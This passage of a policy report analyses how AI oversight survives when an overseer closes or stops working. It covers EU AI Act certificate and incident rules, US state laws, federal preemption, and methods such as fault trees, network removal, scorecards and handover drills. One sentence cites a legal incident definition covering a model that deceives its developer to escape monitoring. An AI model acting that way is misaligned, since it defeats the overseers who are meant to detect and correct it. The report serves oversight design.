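A fairer sample would start with a complete list of removals and follow each function, whether or not anyone tried to save it. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees at once, which provides such a list. For each committee, a researcher could record whether anyone was still doing its work a year later and, if so, who they were and what powers they had.

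## What AI laws provide for when an overseer disappears

Arthur Andersen's clients found new auditors quickly because the law required every listed company to have an auditor. Lawmakers can write similar rules for AI, so that when an overseer closes, either another takes over or the activity has to stop. The EU has done this in detail for the private bodies that certify some high-risk AI systems. For most other overseers, including those overseeing the most advanced models, AI laws specify who does the job but not what happens if that body stops.

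### When a certifying body stops work

Before selling certain high-risk AI systems in the EU, a company needs a certificate from a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to check products. Article 36 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, determines what happens to those certificates if the notified body closes or loses its designation.

| Event | What keeps existing certificates valid | Time limits |
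|---|---|---|
| The body closes | Another notified body accepts responsibility in writing | One year's notice of a planned closure, then nine months for the new body to reassess every system |
| The authority suspends or restricts the designation | The authority confirms that there is no risk and sets a timetable for putting things right, or it halts new certificates and makes sure that somebody monitors the old ones | One month for the authority to confirm, or three months for the company to find a temporary monitor if the suspended body cannot do the job |
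| The authority withdraws the designation | A national authority confirms that there is no risk, and another notified body takes over at once | Nine months, with extensions of three months at a time, up to 12 months altogether |

If a notified body that has certified 40 biometric systems goes bankrupt, each system's maker must find another body to take responsibility, and that body has nine months to assess the system in full. If the remaining bodies can assess only 25 systems in that time, the other 15 lose their certificates and their makers can no longer sell them. The rule therefore errs on the side of safety, because companies cannot skip the assessment when assessors are scarce. It also gives companies a commercial reason to find and pay a substitute, although the same pressure could lead an overloaded substitute to assess systems superficially.

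Article 36 covers only a small part of AI oversight. Outside regulated products such as medical devices, notified bodies currently deal only with biometric systems, according to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act. General-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, need no certificate. The Omnibus also postponed most rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so companies don't yet need the certificates that Article 36 protects.

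For 18 months, the Omnibus enlarges the pool of substitutes by letting bodies that already certify products under other EU laws assess the AI in those products, under certain conditions. The regulation took effect in late July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The temporary power will therefore end in January 2028, about six months before the rules for those products apply. Once it ends, a certifier will need its own designation under the AI Act to be available as a substitute.

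### Who receives a serious-incident report in the EU

For incidents, the recipient depends on what kind of AI was involved and who built it.

| What the incident involves | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose model with systemic risk (Article 55) | The AI Office, part of the European Commission, and national authorities where appropriate | "Without undue delay" |
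| Most high-risk systems (Article 73) | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, usually 15 otherwise |
| A high-risk system that only the AI Office supervises (Article 75) | The AI Office, which informs the authority in the company's home country | As under Article 73 |

Suppose an American company with its EU base in Ireland sells a tool that ranks emergency calls, and someone in Portugal dies because the tool ranked a call too low. If the company built the tool on another firm's model, it reports the death to the Portuguese authority. If it built the tool on its own model, it reports the death to the AI Office, which informs the Irish authority. The new paragraph in Article 75 does not provide for sending a copy to the Portuguese authority.

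The copy sent to Ireland provides redundancy of information but not of power. If the AI Office lost the report, the Irish authority would still have its copy but could not open its own case against the company.

The high-risk rules also cover few systems so far, because the Omnibus postponed the provisions that define which systems are high-risk. Companies will therefore probably send few reports under Articles 73 and 75 before December 2027.

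### Where the AI Office acts alone

The AI Office now has exclusive power over AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group provides both. National authorities keep power over some of these systems, such as those in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts. The Office also has exclusive power over AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The European Union says the change is needed to keep supervision coherent, since the Commission already supervises the underlying models.

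National authorities may inspect a company in their own country on the AI Office's behalf, but only if the Office asks them to. If a national authority suspects a violation, it can send the Office a reasoned request to look into it. The Office then has four months to announce that it will act or explain why it won't. If it declines, the new articles do not return the case to the national authority. Europe therefore has up to 27 authorities with relevant skills, but none can take over from the Office on its own initiative.

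If the Office ignored its request, a member state could go to court under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets a state call on an EU institution to act and sue it if it has taken no position after two months. But a reasoned refusal counts as a position, so the state could not use this remedy if the Office explained why it would not act.

Other provisions limit the harm from a temporary failure. The Office has five years from the end of a continuing violation to impose a penalty, so an office that lost its staff for a year could still pursue most of the cases it had missed. It can recover the cost of an enforcement case from the offending company. It must also publish its decisions on violations and binding commitments, which the American testing center never had to do. The regulation does not protect the Office's budget in the same way. A recital,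 the explanatory part of the regulation, urges the Commission to give the Office enough permanent experts but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

### Countries that have not named an authority

Many functions under the AI Act still belong to national authorities, but by Rost's count about half of the member states had none at the August 2025 deadline. The Omnibus cites this delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules but does not name the countries responsible.

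In a country with no authority, a company has nobody to send an Article 73 report to, but another country's authority can do part of the work. Under Article 79 of the AI Act, an authority that finds a dangerous system can restrict it at home and notify the other member states. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and every other member state must also take appropriate steps. A Spanish investigation could get a faulty system withdrawn across the EU this way. This would not help with a system sold only in the country without an authority, and that country would still need somebody to enforce the withdrawal.

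The quickest remedy is probably to give the work to an existing agency. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) compares this with founding a new agency, which could recruit specialists but would take a long time to set up. An existing agency could start sooner but might concentrate on the industry it already knows. The paper favours a centre of AI expertise inside an existing regulator, such as Germany's banking or network authority. A country that chose such a centre for speed would make it dependent on the same budget and leadership as its host.

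### Could one American state replace another?

In the United States, states have written much of the law on reporting AI incidents. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which sets a 72-hour deadline from January 2027, uses the same definition of an incident, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*.

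A developer covered by both laws will therefore have to report the same incident to both states. If either state stopped accepting reports, the other would still receive them, though California might receive them up to 12 days later than New York would have.

Enforcement is harder to replace. Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and New York's attorney general enforces New York's law. If California's attorney general chose not to act, New York could punish a developer for failing to report to New York, but could not make it follow California's rules. The two states do make their political decisions separately, so a new governor in one would not affect the other.

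SB 53 also allows a federal reporting rule to substitute for California's. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal rule that is at least as strict, and developers can then meet SB 53's reporting duty by following it, even if it doesn't require a report to California. This would spare companies duplicate paperwork, but would leave one recipient of the reports instead of two. California could withdraw the designation if the federal rule weakened, but it might not notice quickly if a federal agency stopped reading the reports.

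California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, has the attorney general designate private organisations, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models. The attorney general can also revoke a designation. AB 1405, from the same year, requires AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which also accepts complaints about them. A public register would make it easier to find a new auditor. But a developer has to replace a lost auditor only if the law makes audits compulsory, and can do so smoothly only if the law also covers the time between auditors, as Article 36 of the EU AI Act does for certificates.

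### Preemption removes many overseers at once

Federal *preemption*, the displacement of state law by federal law, could end several of these arrangements at once, so having laws in several states provides little protection against it. Suppose five states have reporting laws, and each has a 10% chance of repealing its own over the next ten years. If they decide independently, the chance that all five laws disappear is one in 100,000. If Congress also has a 10% chance of preempting them all in that time, the chance rises to about 10%.

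Congress has so far been reluctant to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration has also tried to make federal infrastructure money depend on a state's AI rules, according to Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully*. Neither step cancels a state law by itself, since that takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. But a state that needs the money may weaken its own rules.

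Preemption returned in 2026 in a draft of the Great American AI Act by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Transformer reported that the preemption clause was too broad for most Democrats, and that by July the bill had almost no chance of passing in the current Congress as a result. The sponsors then tried to pass other parts of the bill separately.

There are good arguments for a uniform rule. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state can in effect set the rules for people who cannot vote there. Different definitions of an incident create friction, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* points out, because each definition determines what companies must do. Most state attorneys general lack the technical staff to evaluate AI products. A single national recipient of reports could also notice a pattern that state offices would each see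 only in part.

The EU accepted similar arguments when it made the AI Office the sole supervisor of some systems, but it gave the Office all the powers of the authorities it replaced. If a federal law cancelled state reporting duties without creating federal ones, nobody would receive the reports.

Congress could also set a single rule and let several authorities enforce it. For example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can all enforce the federal law on children's online privacy. A state must normally notify the FTC before suing, and it can't sue a company over the same violation while the FTC's case is pending. An AI law on this model would give companies a single definition and a single deadline, and the states could still act if the federal agency did not.

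### A route to court after 180 days

An agency can also stop performing a function by leaving cases undecided. Asterisk describes a remedy for this in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress. An employee who suffers retaliation after reporting a danger would complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days, she could take her case to a federal district court.

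The bill would also protect more kinds of disclosure than most existing whistleblower laws, which cover reports of illegal conduct. Few federal laws regulate AI, so an engineer who sees a model show dangerous abilities before release may have no clearly protected way to report them. The bill would protect reports of AI security vulnerabilities and of a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, as long as the employee reasonably believes the problem exists.

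Under this design, the substitute gains the power to act if the agency has not acted by a set date. Nobody has to prove that the agency has become hostile or lost its staff. The EU also sets a four-month deadline for the AI Office, but a refusal by the Office does not give anyone else the power to act.

The route has limits. Six months is a long wait for someone who has lost her salary, and court cases are expensive. A hostile department could also hastily reject the complaint before the 180 days were up. Asterisk concedes this, but argues that the department would at least have to take an official position that the public could examine. More fundamentally, the court would decide only whether the company had punished the employee unlawfully. It would not test the model or order the company to fix it, so the route protects the supply of information but still relies on someone else to correct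 the problem.

### What a basis in statute protects

Congress has considered protecting the American testing center in a different way, by writing it into law. The center's tasks currently rest on decisions that the executive branch can change. The AI Security and Innovation Act would give the center a statutory basis and raise its funding to $20 million a year. Some lawmakers wanted more funding, but a House procedural rule prevents such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, according to Transformer. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the center out of NIST and give it more authority.

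The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million, move the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license and supervise private organisations that audit AI models. The largest developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. If one auditor closed, its clients would have to hire another. But the center would be the only licensing body, so its loss could stop the approval of new auditors nationwide.

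A statute would make the center harder to abolish, because Congress would have to pass another law to do it. It would protect less well against an order to stop publishing, like the one the center received in 2026. A law that only listed the center's existing tasks would not have made that order illegal, because publication was not among them. To protect publication, Congress would have to require the center to publish its results by a fixed date, with exceptions for dangerous details, and name someone who could sue if it did not.

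Statutes do not guarantee funding either. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give its members expert advice on science and technology, and stopped funding it in 1995. Because Congress never repealed the law that established it, the office still legally exists, but it has had no staff for three decades.

### The case for dispersing authority

An essay in Asterisk argues that AI policy should keep working when a president is hostile to it. American policy has relied heavily on the executive branch, through voluntary agreements, executive orders and agencies like NIST. This approach can be fragile. Trump rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI in the first week of his second term. The essay concludes that laws should give power to several institutions, because whoever writes them will not always have allies in office.

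Besides the whistleblower bill, it recommends reviving the Office of Technology Assessment or creating a modern equivalent, so that Congress would not have to rely on lobbyists and the executive branch for technical advice. A more ambitious proposal is a federally funded network of experts at the FTC that state attorneys general, state regulators and courts could consult on neutral terms. A state could then investigate an AI product even if federal officials had no interest in it.

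The essay concedes that dispersed authority would slow a future administration that wanted to introduce good policy quickly, and that some experiments by states or Congress would be unwise. It also acknowledges that the expert network would probably need a Democratic president and a Democratic majority in at least one chamber, because Republicans tend to distrust measures that help regulators bring more lawsuits. The essay still prefers decentralisation for now, on the grounds that nobody yet knows which risks will matter most or which level of government should handle them.

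That argument is strong if the president is hostile but weaker if Congress is. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment by defunding it, and could do the same to a successor or to the FTC's network. It could also preempt the states. The proposed bodies would answer to different people but still depend on Congress for money or legal room to act. State funding for some of the experts would reduce that dependence but lead to some duplicated work.

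### How 144 bodies can leave a job undone

Governments in places that host no developer of the most advanced AI models have already spread oversight across many institutions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines laws, guidance, strategies and bills from such places, including the EU, Britain, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. The documents name 144 governance actors, which at first looks like ample redundancy.

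Only nine of the 144 actors are dedicated AI regulators, and five of those nine have no enforcement powers. About four in five of the actors existed before they took on AI, mostly as ministries or regulators of particular industries. Far fewer overseers are required to do any one job.

| Function | What exists on paper | What remains under a stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing rules | 31 bodies created specifically for AI | Four have enforcement powers, one of which exists only in a bill |
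| Evaluating AI | 136 provisions | Four are binding and require someone to evaluate, and two of those reach the model's developer |
| Noticing breaches of prohibitions | 127 prohibitions | About eight name a monitor other than the regulated party |
| Reporting serious incidents | 27 provisions | Three set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it |

The figure of eight follows from the study's percentages. Of the prohibitions, 56% do not specify who would notice a breach. Of the rest, only 14% specify an outside monitor, such as the police or a ministry that buys AI systems. Eleven jurisdictions have a testing institute or equivalent body whose staff could detect some violations, but no law assigns any of these bodies to monitor a prohibition.

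One reason for such gaps is that a function needs somebody who has all three of the duty to act, the information to know when, and the power to make a company respond. Schwab and colleagues found that technical skill and legal power are usually in different institutions. Of the 11 bodies that evaluate AI, only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's AISI has no statutory mandate, and developers choose which models to submit to it.

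Inherited mandates leave other gaps. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in a country with a data protection authority, a financial supervisor and a cybersecurity agency. All three may receive reports about AI, but this incident meets none of their conditions because no personal data has leaked, no suspicious payment has occurred and no computer system has failed. Adding a telecommunications regulator as a fourth overseer would not help. South Korea is a real example. Its general AI law places binding duties on developers, but the study found a duty to report serious incidents only in voluntary guidelines for financial companies.

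Laws can also leave out a function. None of the 20 jurisdictions has a binding duty to report a near miss, though California's definition covers some dangerous events that have not yet hurt anyone, such as a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. If California stopped collecting those reports before New York's law took effect, no binding rule in the 20 jurisdictions would replace them.

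None of the 20 makes a body responsible for combining reports from different companies, either. If the same model gave slightly wrong doses in five hospitals, each hospital might treat its case as too minor to report. All five could then have complete records without anyone knowing there was a pattern.

The study may make some countries look weaker than they are, because Schwab and colleagues recorded what documents require rather than what officials do, and left out defence and national security. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey", even when it is not legally binding. This unwritten authority can work well while the ministry is active. It is harder to pass on, because a successor would inherit the guidance but not necessarily the companies' habit of following it.

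Governments could close many of these gaps at little cost and without creating a new institution. A government that already has a testing institute could name it as the monitor for a particular prohibition, require a regulator to respond to its findings within a fixed time, and specify who takes over if either body fails to act. This would need a clearer mandate and probably some more staff.

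## Methods for testing whether oversight would survive a loss

Analysts can investigate in advance which jobs would stop if a governance actor closed, which a count of 144 actors doesn't show. They can use methods that engineers, network scientists and emergency planners already use. The US publication halt of June 2026 is a good test of these methods because most of the relevant facts about the American testing center were public by that spring.

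### Removing one actor at a time

Under the N-1 criterion, electricity grid operators plan for the loss of any single important part, such as a power line or a generator. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) requires the remaining parts to cope with the loss without exceeding safety limits, for instance on voltage. Each operator keeps a list of possible losses and simulates each one.

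The same procedure works for oversight. An analyst lists functions in rows and actors in columns, marks which actors perform each function, then deletes one column at a time and looks for empty rows. Suppose a country has the following arrangement.

| Function | Government lab | Foreign institute | Private evaluator | State office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Publishing results | | Yes | Yes | |
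| Receiving incident reports | | | | Yes |
| Issuing binding orders | | | | Yes |

Removing any one of the three evaluators stops no oversight function, but removing the state office stops two, because nobody else receives incident reports or can order a developer to fix a model. If the government can afford one more overseer, a backup for the state office would therefore do more good than a fourth evaluator.

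The grid rule is stricter than a search for empty rows, since the remaining actors must also have enough capacity to do the work. Suppose developers release 20 models a year, and the government lab can test 12, the foreign institute eight and the private evaluator six. If the private evaluator closes, the other two can still test all 20. If the foreign institute closes, two models go untested, and if the government lab closes, six do. The analyst therefore needs to know each actor's capacity and set a minimum standard for each function, such as testing every model before release.

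European grid operators must also treat the grid that remains after a loss as their new starting point. If the private evaluator in the example closes, the foreign institute becomes the only publisher, with no backup. An analyst would then have to redo last year's table.

Analysts should delete single cells as well as whole columns. Deleting only whole columns would have missed the American halt, because the center kept testing and lost only its general permission to publish. Analysts also have to define the rows narrowly, because a row for "outside assessments of American models" would have hidden that nobody backed up the US government's own assessments.

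The table is misleading if it records actors' duties instead of what they do. Grid operators have made a similar mistake. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. *The SO presents its report* (2025), by the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, attributes the blackout to a series of events that far exceeded the N-1 criterion. The company's calculations had assumed that every power plant met its legal obligations, but some plants did not control voltage as the rules required.

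Red Eléctrica had an interest in stressing other companies' failures, but the expert panel of ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, also concluded that several factors together made voltage rise quickly and generators disconnect in a cascade. In AI oversight, an analyst would be mistaken to count a national authority as a backup because the AI Act requires one, when the country has not yet named it.

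### Adding inputs and listing cut sets

Removing actors one at a time also misses cases where several are lost to the same cause. Grid operators call these *exceptional contingencies* and must plan for them if the impact would be high, or if the weather or operating conditions make them much more likely. Political conditions can likewise make the loss of an overseer more likely. By the end of May 2026, the White House had removed the American center's director and, according to the report carried by the Hindustan Times, had told the center to delete an announcement of new testing agreements. An analyst following the grid rule would then have planned for further White House restrictions.

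To find shared causes, the analyst adds the inputs each actor needs, such as money, access and legal permission. Suppose all three evaluators in the example need the developer's permission to test its models. If the developer withdraws it, testing stops even though every evaluator is still operating. Publishing also stops once the evaluators have reported all their earlier results.

Engineers draw such dependencies as a *fault tree*, a diagram that works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. At an OR gate, any one cause is enough, while at an AND gate all the causes must occur together. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* explains how the tree yields *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of events that would cause the failure. If a minimal cut set contains only one event, that event is a single point of failure. The example has the following minimal cut sets.

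| Function that stops | Minimal cut sets |
|---|---|
| Testing models | {developer's permission}; {government lab, foreign institute, private evaluator} |
| Publishing new results | {developer's permission}; {foreign institute, private evaluator} |
| Receiving incident reports | {state office} |
| Issuing binding orders | {state office} |

Losing all three evaluators would also stop publication, but that combination is not minimal, because losing just the foreign institute and the private evaluator is enough.

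Cut sets also help a government decide what to protect. Suppose each of the three evaluators has a 10% chance of closing in a given year, the developer has a 5% chance of withdrawing permission, and these events are independent. The chance that testing stops is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³, or about 5.1%. A fourth evaluator would reduce it only to 5.0%, while a law that halved the chance of withdrawal would reduce it to 2.6%. If the evaluators share a funder, the analyst can add the loss of that funder to the tree as another event. For shared causes that are harder to name, the analyst can use a beta factor.

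This method could have given the most specific warning about the American center. The center needed staff, developers' models and the administration's consent to publish assessments of unreleased models, so losing any one of them would have stopped publication. But a fault tree contains only the causes that somebody thought to include, and an analyst might have left out the administration's consent because officials had let the center publish until then.

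The same name can also appear in several overseers' trees. The White House restricted the American center and reportedly delayed AISI's access to new models, so an analyst who drew separate trees for the two institutes should compare the trees before treating the institutes as independent.

The people who commission the analysis also have to accept its results. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes an early calculation that gave an unacceptably low chance of mission success. The result discouraged NASA from using quantitative risk analysis, and the agency relied on qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

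### Removing nodes from a network

A table becomes unwieldy with hundreds of organisations. Network analysis instead represents each organisation as a node and each relationship as a link. The analyst then removes nodes and measures how well the rest stay connected.

Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, compared removing nodes at random with removing targeted ones. They generated two kinds of network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, most nodes had about the same number of links, while in the other, a *scale-free* network, most had only a few and a small number of hubs had very many. After each removal, they measured the average number of steps on the shortest path between two nodes.

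When 5% of the scale-free network's nodes failed at random, the average path stayed the same length, because most of the lost nodes had few connections. When Albert and colleagues removed the best-connected 5% instead, the average path doubled. In the more even network, it made little difference which nodes they removed. They found the same weakness in a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes. Removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled the average path, while removing 2.5% at random did not change it.

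Removing oversight actors at random might represent scattered closures and staff losses. But a government or company that wants less scrutiny would choose its target, so an arrangement that survives random losses may still be easy to disable.

Which node seems most important depends on how the analyst ranks them, and some rankings can miss the most damaging loss. *The Hidden Geometry of Global Aid* (2025) removed funders from a network of international aid in which 98.6% of organisations initially belonged to one connected group. Removing the funder with the most outgoing links reduced that to 51%, but removing the ten funders that had paid out the most money still left 90% connected.

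The result also depends on what is measured after the removals. When the aid study took into account the direction in which money moved, money could still flow between only about 15% of the original pairs of organisations after the seven biggest spenders were removed. Oversight also has a direction, since incident reports go to a regulator and orders come back. A map that shows only who is in contact with whom would show these as the same link.

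The following studies map parts of the AI field, but none removes oversight bodies and measures which functions stop. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) comes closest in method. It found that the best-connected 1% of authors accounted for 58% of the shortest paths between AI safety and AI ethics research. Removing 100 well-connected authors broke the links between the two fields much faster than in randomised comparison networks. Losing a collaboration link is less serious than losing a power to inspect, though, because researchers can still read each other's papers.

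Another study, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), identifies organisations that connect otherwise separate communities in the production of chips, data and models. This could help an analyst find companies on which several evaluators depend, such as a cloud provider, but the study doesn't cover the evaluators' own work. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) proposes a broader map for finding bottlenecks, which would include how rules in one field affect another. Cihon and colleagues had already suggested using network analysis to monitor international AI governance in 2020.

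Connectivity is a poor measure of authority. Suppose the three evaluators all work with one another and with the developer, while the state office deals only with the developer. The state office has one link, each evaluator has three, and the developer has four. Removing the state office leaves everyone else connected and shortens the average path from 1.3 steps to 1. The network has improved by this measure, although nobody left in it can receive incident reports or issue binding orders.

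Skill is also hard to see in a network. Two evaluators may each have ten links, while only one employs people who can test whether a model can help with biological weapons. A network would not have shown the publication halt either, because the American center kept its contacts with developers and other agencies. An analyst could draw separate networks for access, findings and orders, but would first need to know who performs each function. It therefore makes sense to start with the table, then use network analysis to look for shared dependencies among a large number of actors.

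### Rating arrangements on a scorecard

Scorecards can take account of authority, skill and political support, but they rely more on judgement. Rost rates six arrangements on legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility (whether an outside body can correct or stop an AI system), non-domination (whether the people affected can challenge decisions), subsidiarity (whether authority lies at the right level of government) and institutional resilience.

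Each arrangement is rated "strong", "adequate", "strained" or "failing" on every dimension. A "strong" rating for resilience requires several redundant mechanisms, different kinds of institution and proven capacity under stress. A "failing" rating means single points of failure, no redundancy and demonstrated fragility. The table gives the resilience ratings.

| Arrangement | Resilience | Main reasons |
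|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in US state courts | Adequate | Courts use several tools and states decide separately, but nobody monitors them nationally |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules for AI medical devices | Strained | The FDA lost about 15% of its workforce as submissions increased, and monitors devices less well after approval |
| EU AI Act | Adequate | Several layers of authorities could compensate for one another, but most do not yet operate |
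| International nuclear safeguards, as a model for AI | Adequate | The system adapted its methods and survived North Korea's withdrawal |
| AISI | Strained | It has no basis in statute, politicians have changed its scope, and nothing would replace it, though its open-source tools would remain |
| Developers' voluntary commitments | Failing | No outside mechanism takes over when a company's safety governance fails |

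No arrangement is "strong" on resilience. The FDA's result shows why a scorecard should rate resilience separately. Rost considers the agency strong on accountability and corrigibility because it can recall products and withdraw their authorisation, but those powers are less useful if too few people remain to review devices.

Rost, who made these ratings alone, calls the EU's resilience rating borderline because a more sceptical analyst could argue that redundancy counts only once institutions have faced stress. AISI's "strained" rating is debatable too, although he doesn't list it as borderline. He defines a "strained" arrangement as having some redundancy, yet he finds that nothing would replace AISI.

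Using more raters would show how much these ratings depend on the rater. Rost suggests following V-Dem, a democracy research project that collects ratings from many experts and uses a statistical model to measure their disagreement. Until somebody does this for AI oversight, a difference of one level between two arrangements may mostly reflect the analyst's temperament.

Adding up the ratings could also mislead readers, who might count five "adequate" ratings as five separate protections when all five have the same weakness. The six dimensions come from *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026), which argues that checks that normally work independently can weaken together if an AI system becomes far more capable than its overseers, because they all depend on people's ability to judge the system.

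Rost did not rate the American center, but by mid-2025 it, like AISI, had no statute, and its scope was open to political change. A scorecard could therefore have rated it as fragile before the halt. But AISI kept publishing despite the same weaknesses, so the rating would not have shown which institute would stop publishing, or that the American one would keep testing.

### Exercises and scenario tests

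Exercises let an organisation check a table's or scorecard's assumptions about what people can do. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented emergency, while in a drill they carry out part of the response.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI developers' safety policies focus on preventing harm but neglect how organisations would coordinate if prevention failed. It proposes a public *Scenario Response Registry*.

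1. An independent panel with rotating members writes scenarios.
2. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans that state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. The registry compares the plans and looks for gaps, overlaps and ways to coordinate.
4. Drills and real incidents show which scenarios and plans need changing.

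Organisations with good plans might get easier access to public computing power or government contracts. They could also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own conditions were met. Mengesha thinks a basic version needs only a set of scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular tabletop exercises.

The proposal deals with harm from AI systems, but the registry could also include the loss of an overseer. In the earlier example, the foreign institute and the private evaluator might each promise to test the next three models if the government lab stopped work for 60 days. A reviewer could then discover that both plans relied on hiring the same five specialists, or that nobody had offered to receive incident reports if the state office closed.

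Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file impressive plans that they can't carry out, or trust the plans too much. The panel could choose the wrong scenarios, and companies or officials could try to influence its choice. A registry run by one public authority could itself disappear, so copies of the plans should be available to at least one body with a different budget and leadership.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA ran two tabletop exercises on AI incidents with companies and other agencies in 2024. It drew on them for a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and the government can share information about AI security incidents. This is useful preparation for an attack, but replacing an overseer is a different problem.

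A handover drill would test replacement more directly. The government lab could stand aside for a month while the private evaluator tested a real model without the lab's help. The organisers would record how long the evaluator took to get the model, set up secure computers and produce a result. They might find that the only person who could approve the evaluator's access worked at the lab.

Even a realistic drill can make oversight look more resilient than it is, because participants usually know the drill is coming, and a developer that cooperates for a month may refuse during a political dispute. The drill also has to test the right scenario. An exercise in early 2026 could have prepared others for the publication halt if its scenario had involved the White House silencing its own testing center, but a federal agency would have been reluctant to write that. This is a good reason to have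 an independent panel, perhaps hosted by a legislature or a foreign partner, choose the scenarios.

### What to record before and after a loss

None of these methods produces a number that shows how well a substitute actually did. Four measures would make real removals easier to compare.

| Measure | What to record | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gap | Time from the last day the old actor performed the function to the first day a substitute does | Six months between the end of testing and a substitute's first test |
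| Share of cases still covered | Cases the substitute handles, divided by all cases the old actor would have handled | 18 of 24 models a year, or 75% |
| Powers retained | Each power separately, such as seeing unreleased models, publishing without approval or ordering a correction | The substitute can see unreleased models but needs approval to publish |
| Errors shared | Planted flaws that both actors miss | Each misses 20 of 100, and both miss the same eight |

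The length of the gap before a substitute starts testing and the share of cases it then covers are most useful together. If developers release 24 models at regular intervals over a year, a six-month gap leaves 12 untested. A substitute with 75% coverage then misses three of the remaining 12, so 15 of the 24 go untested in the first year. An estimate based only on the substitute's coverage would put the number at six.

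A substitute's powers should be listed separately rather than averaged into a score, because an average hides which ones are missing. If a substitute has three of four powers but lacks the power to order a correction, developers can ignore everything it finds.

The errors that two overseers share show how much the second one adds. In the table's example, the two actors together find 92 flaws out of 100, and either one alone finds 80, so losing one means missing 12 more flaws. If both had missed the same 20, losing one would have made no difference to the number found. Analysts have to collect these figures while both actors still exist, because nobody can test an institute after it closes.

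Outsiders can fill in only part of this record for the American halt. The gap in general publication had lasted about five months when the Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the center was still not publishing. The public could not calculate the share of cases still covered without knowing how many models the center had tested since June. Governments could make this calculation possible by requiring testing institutes to publish monthly counts of their evaluations, even when the results must stay secret.

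Regular counts could also reveal an unannounced halt. Suppose an institute publishes two assessments of American models a month on average, at random times. If nothing has changed, the chance of none in two months is e⁻⁴, or about 2%, so a gap that long would justify a question from the legislature. Different kinds of work have to be counted separately, because the American center's July assessment of a Chinese model would have kept its total publication count above zero.
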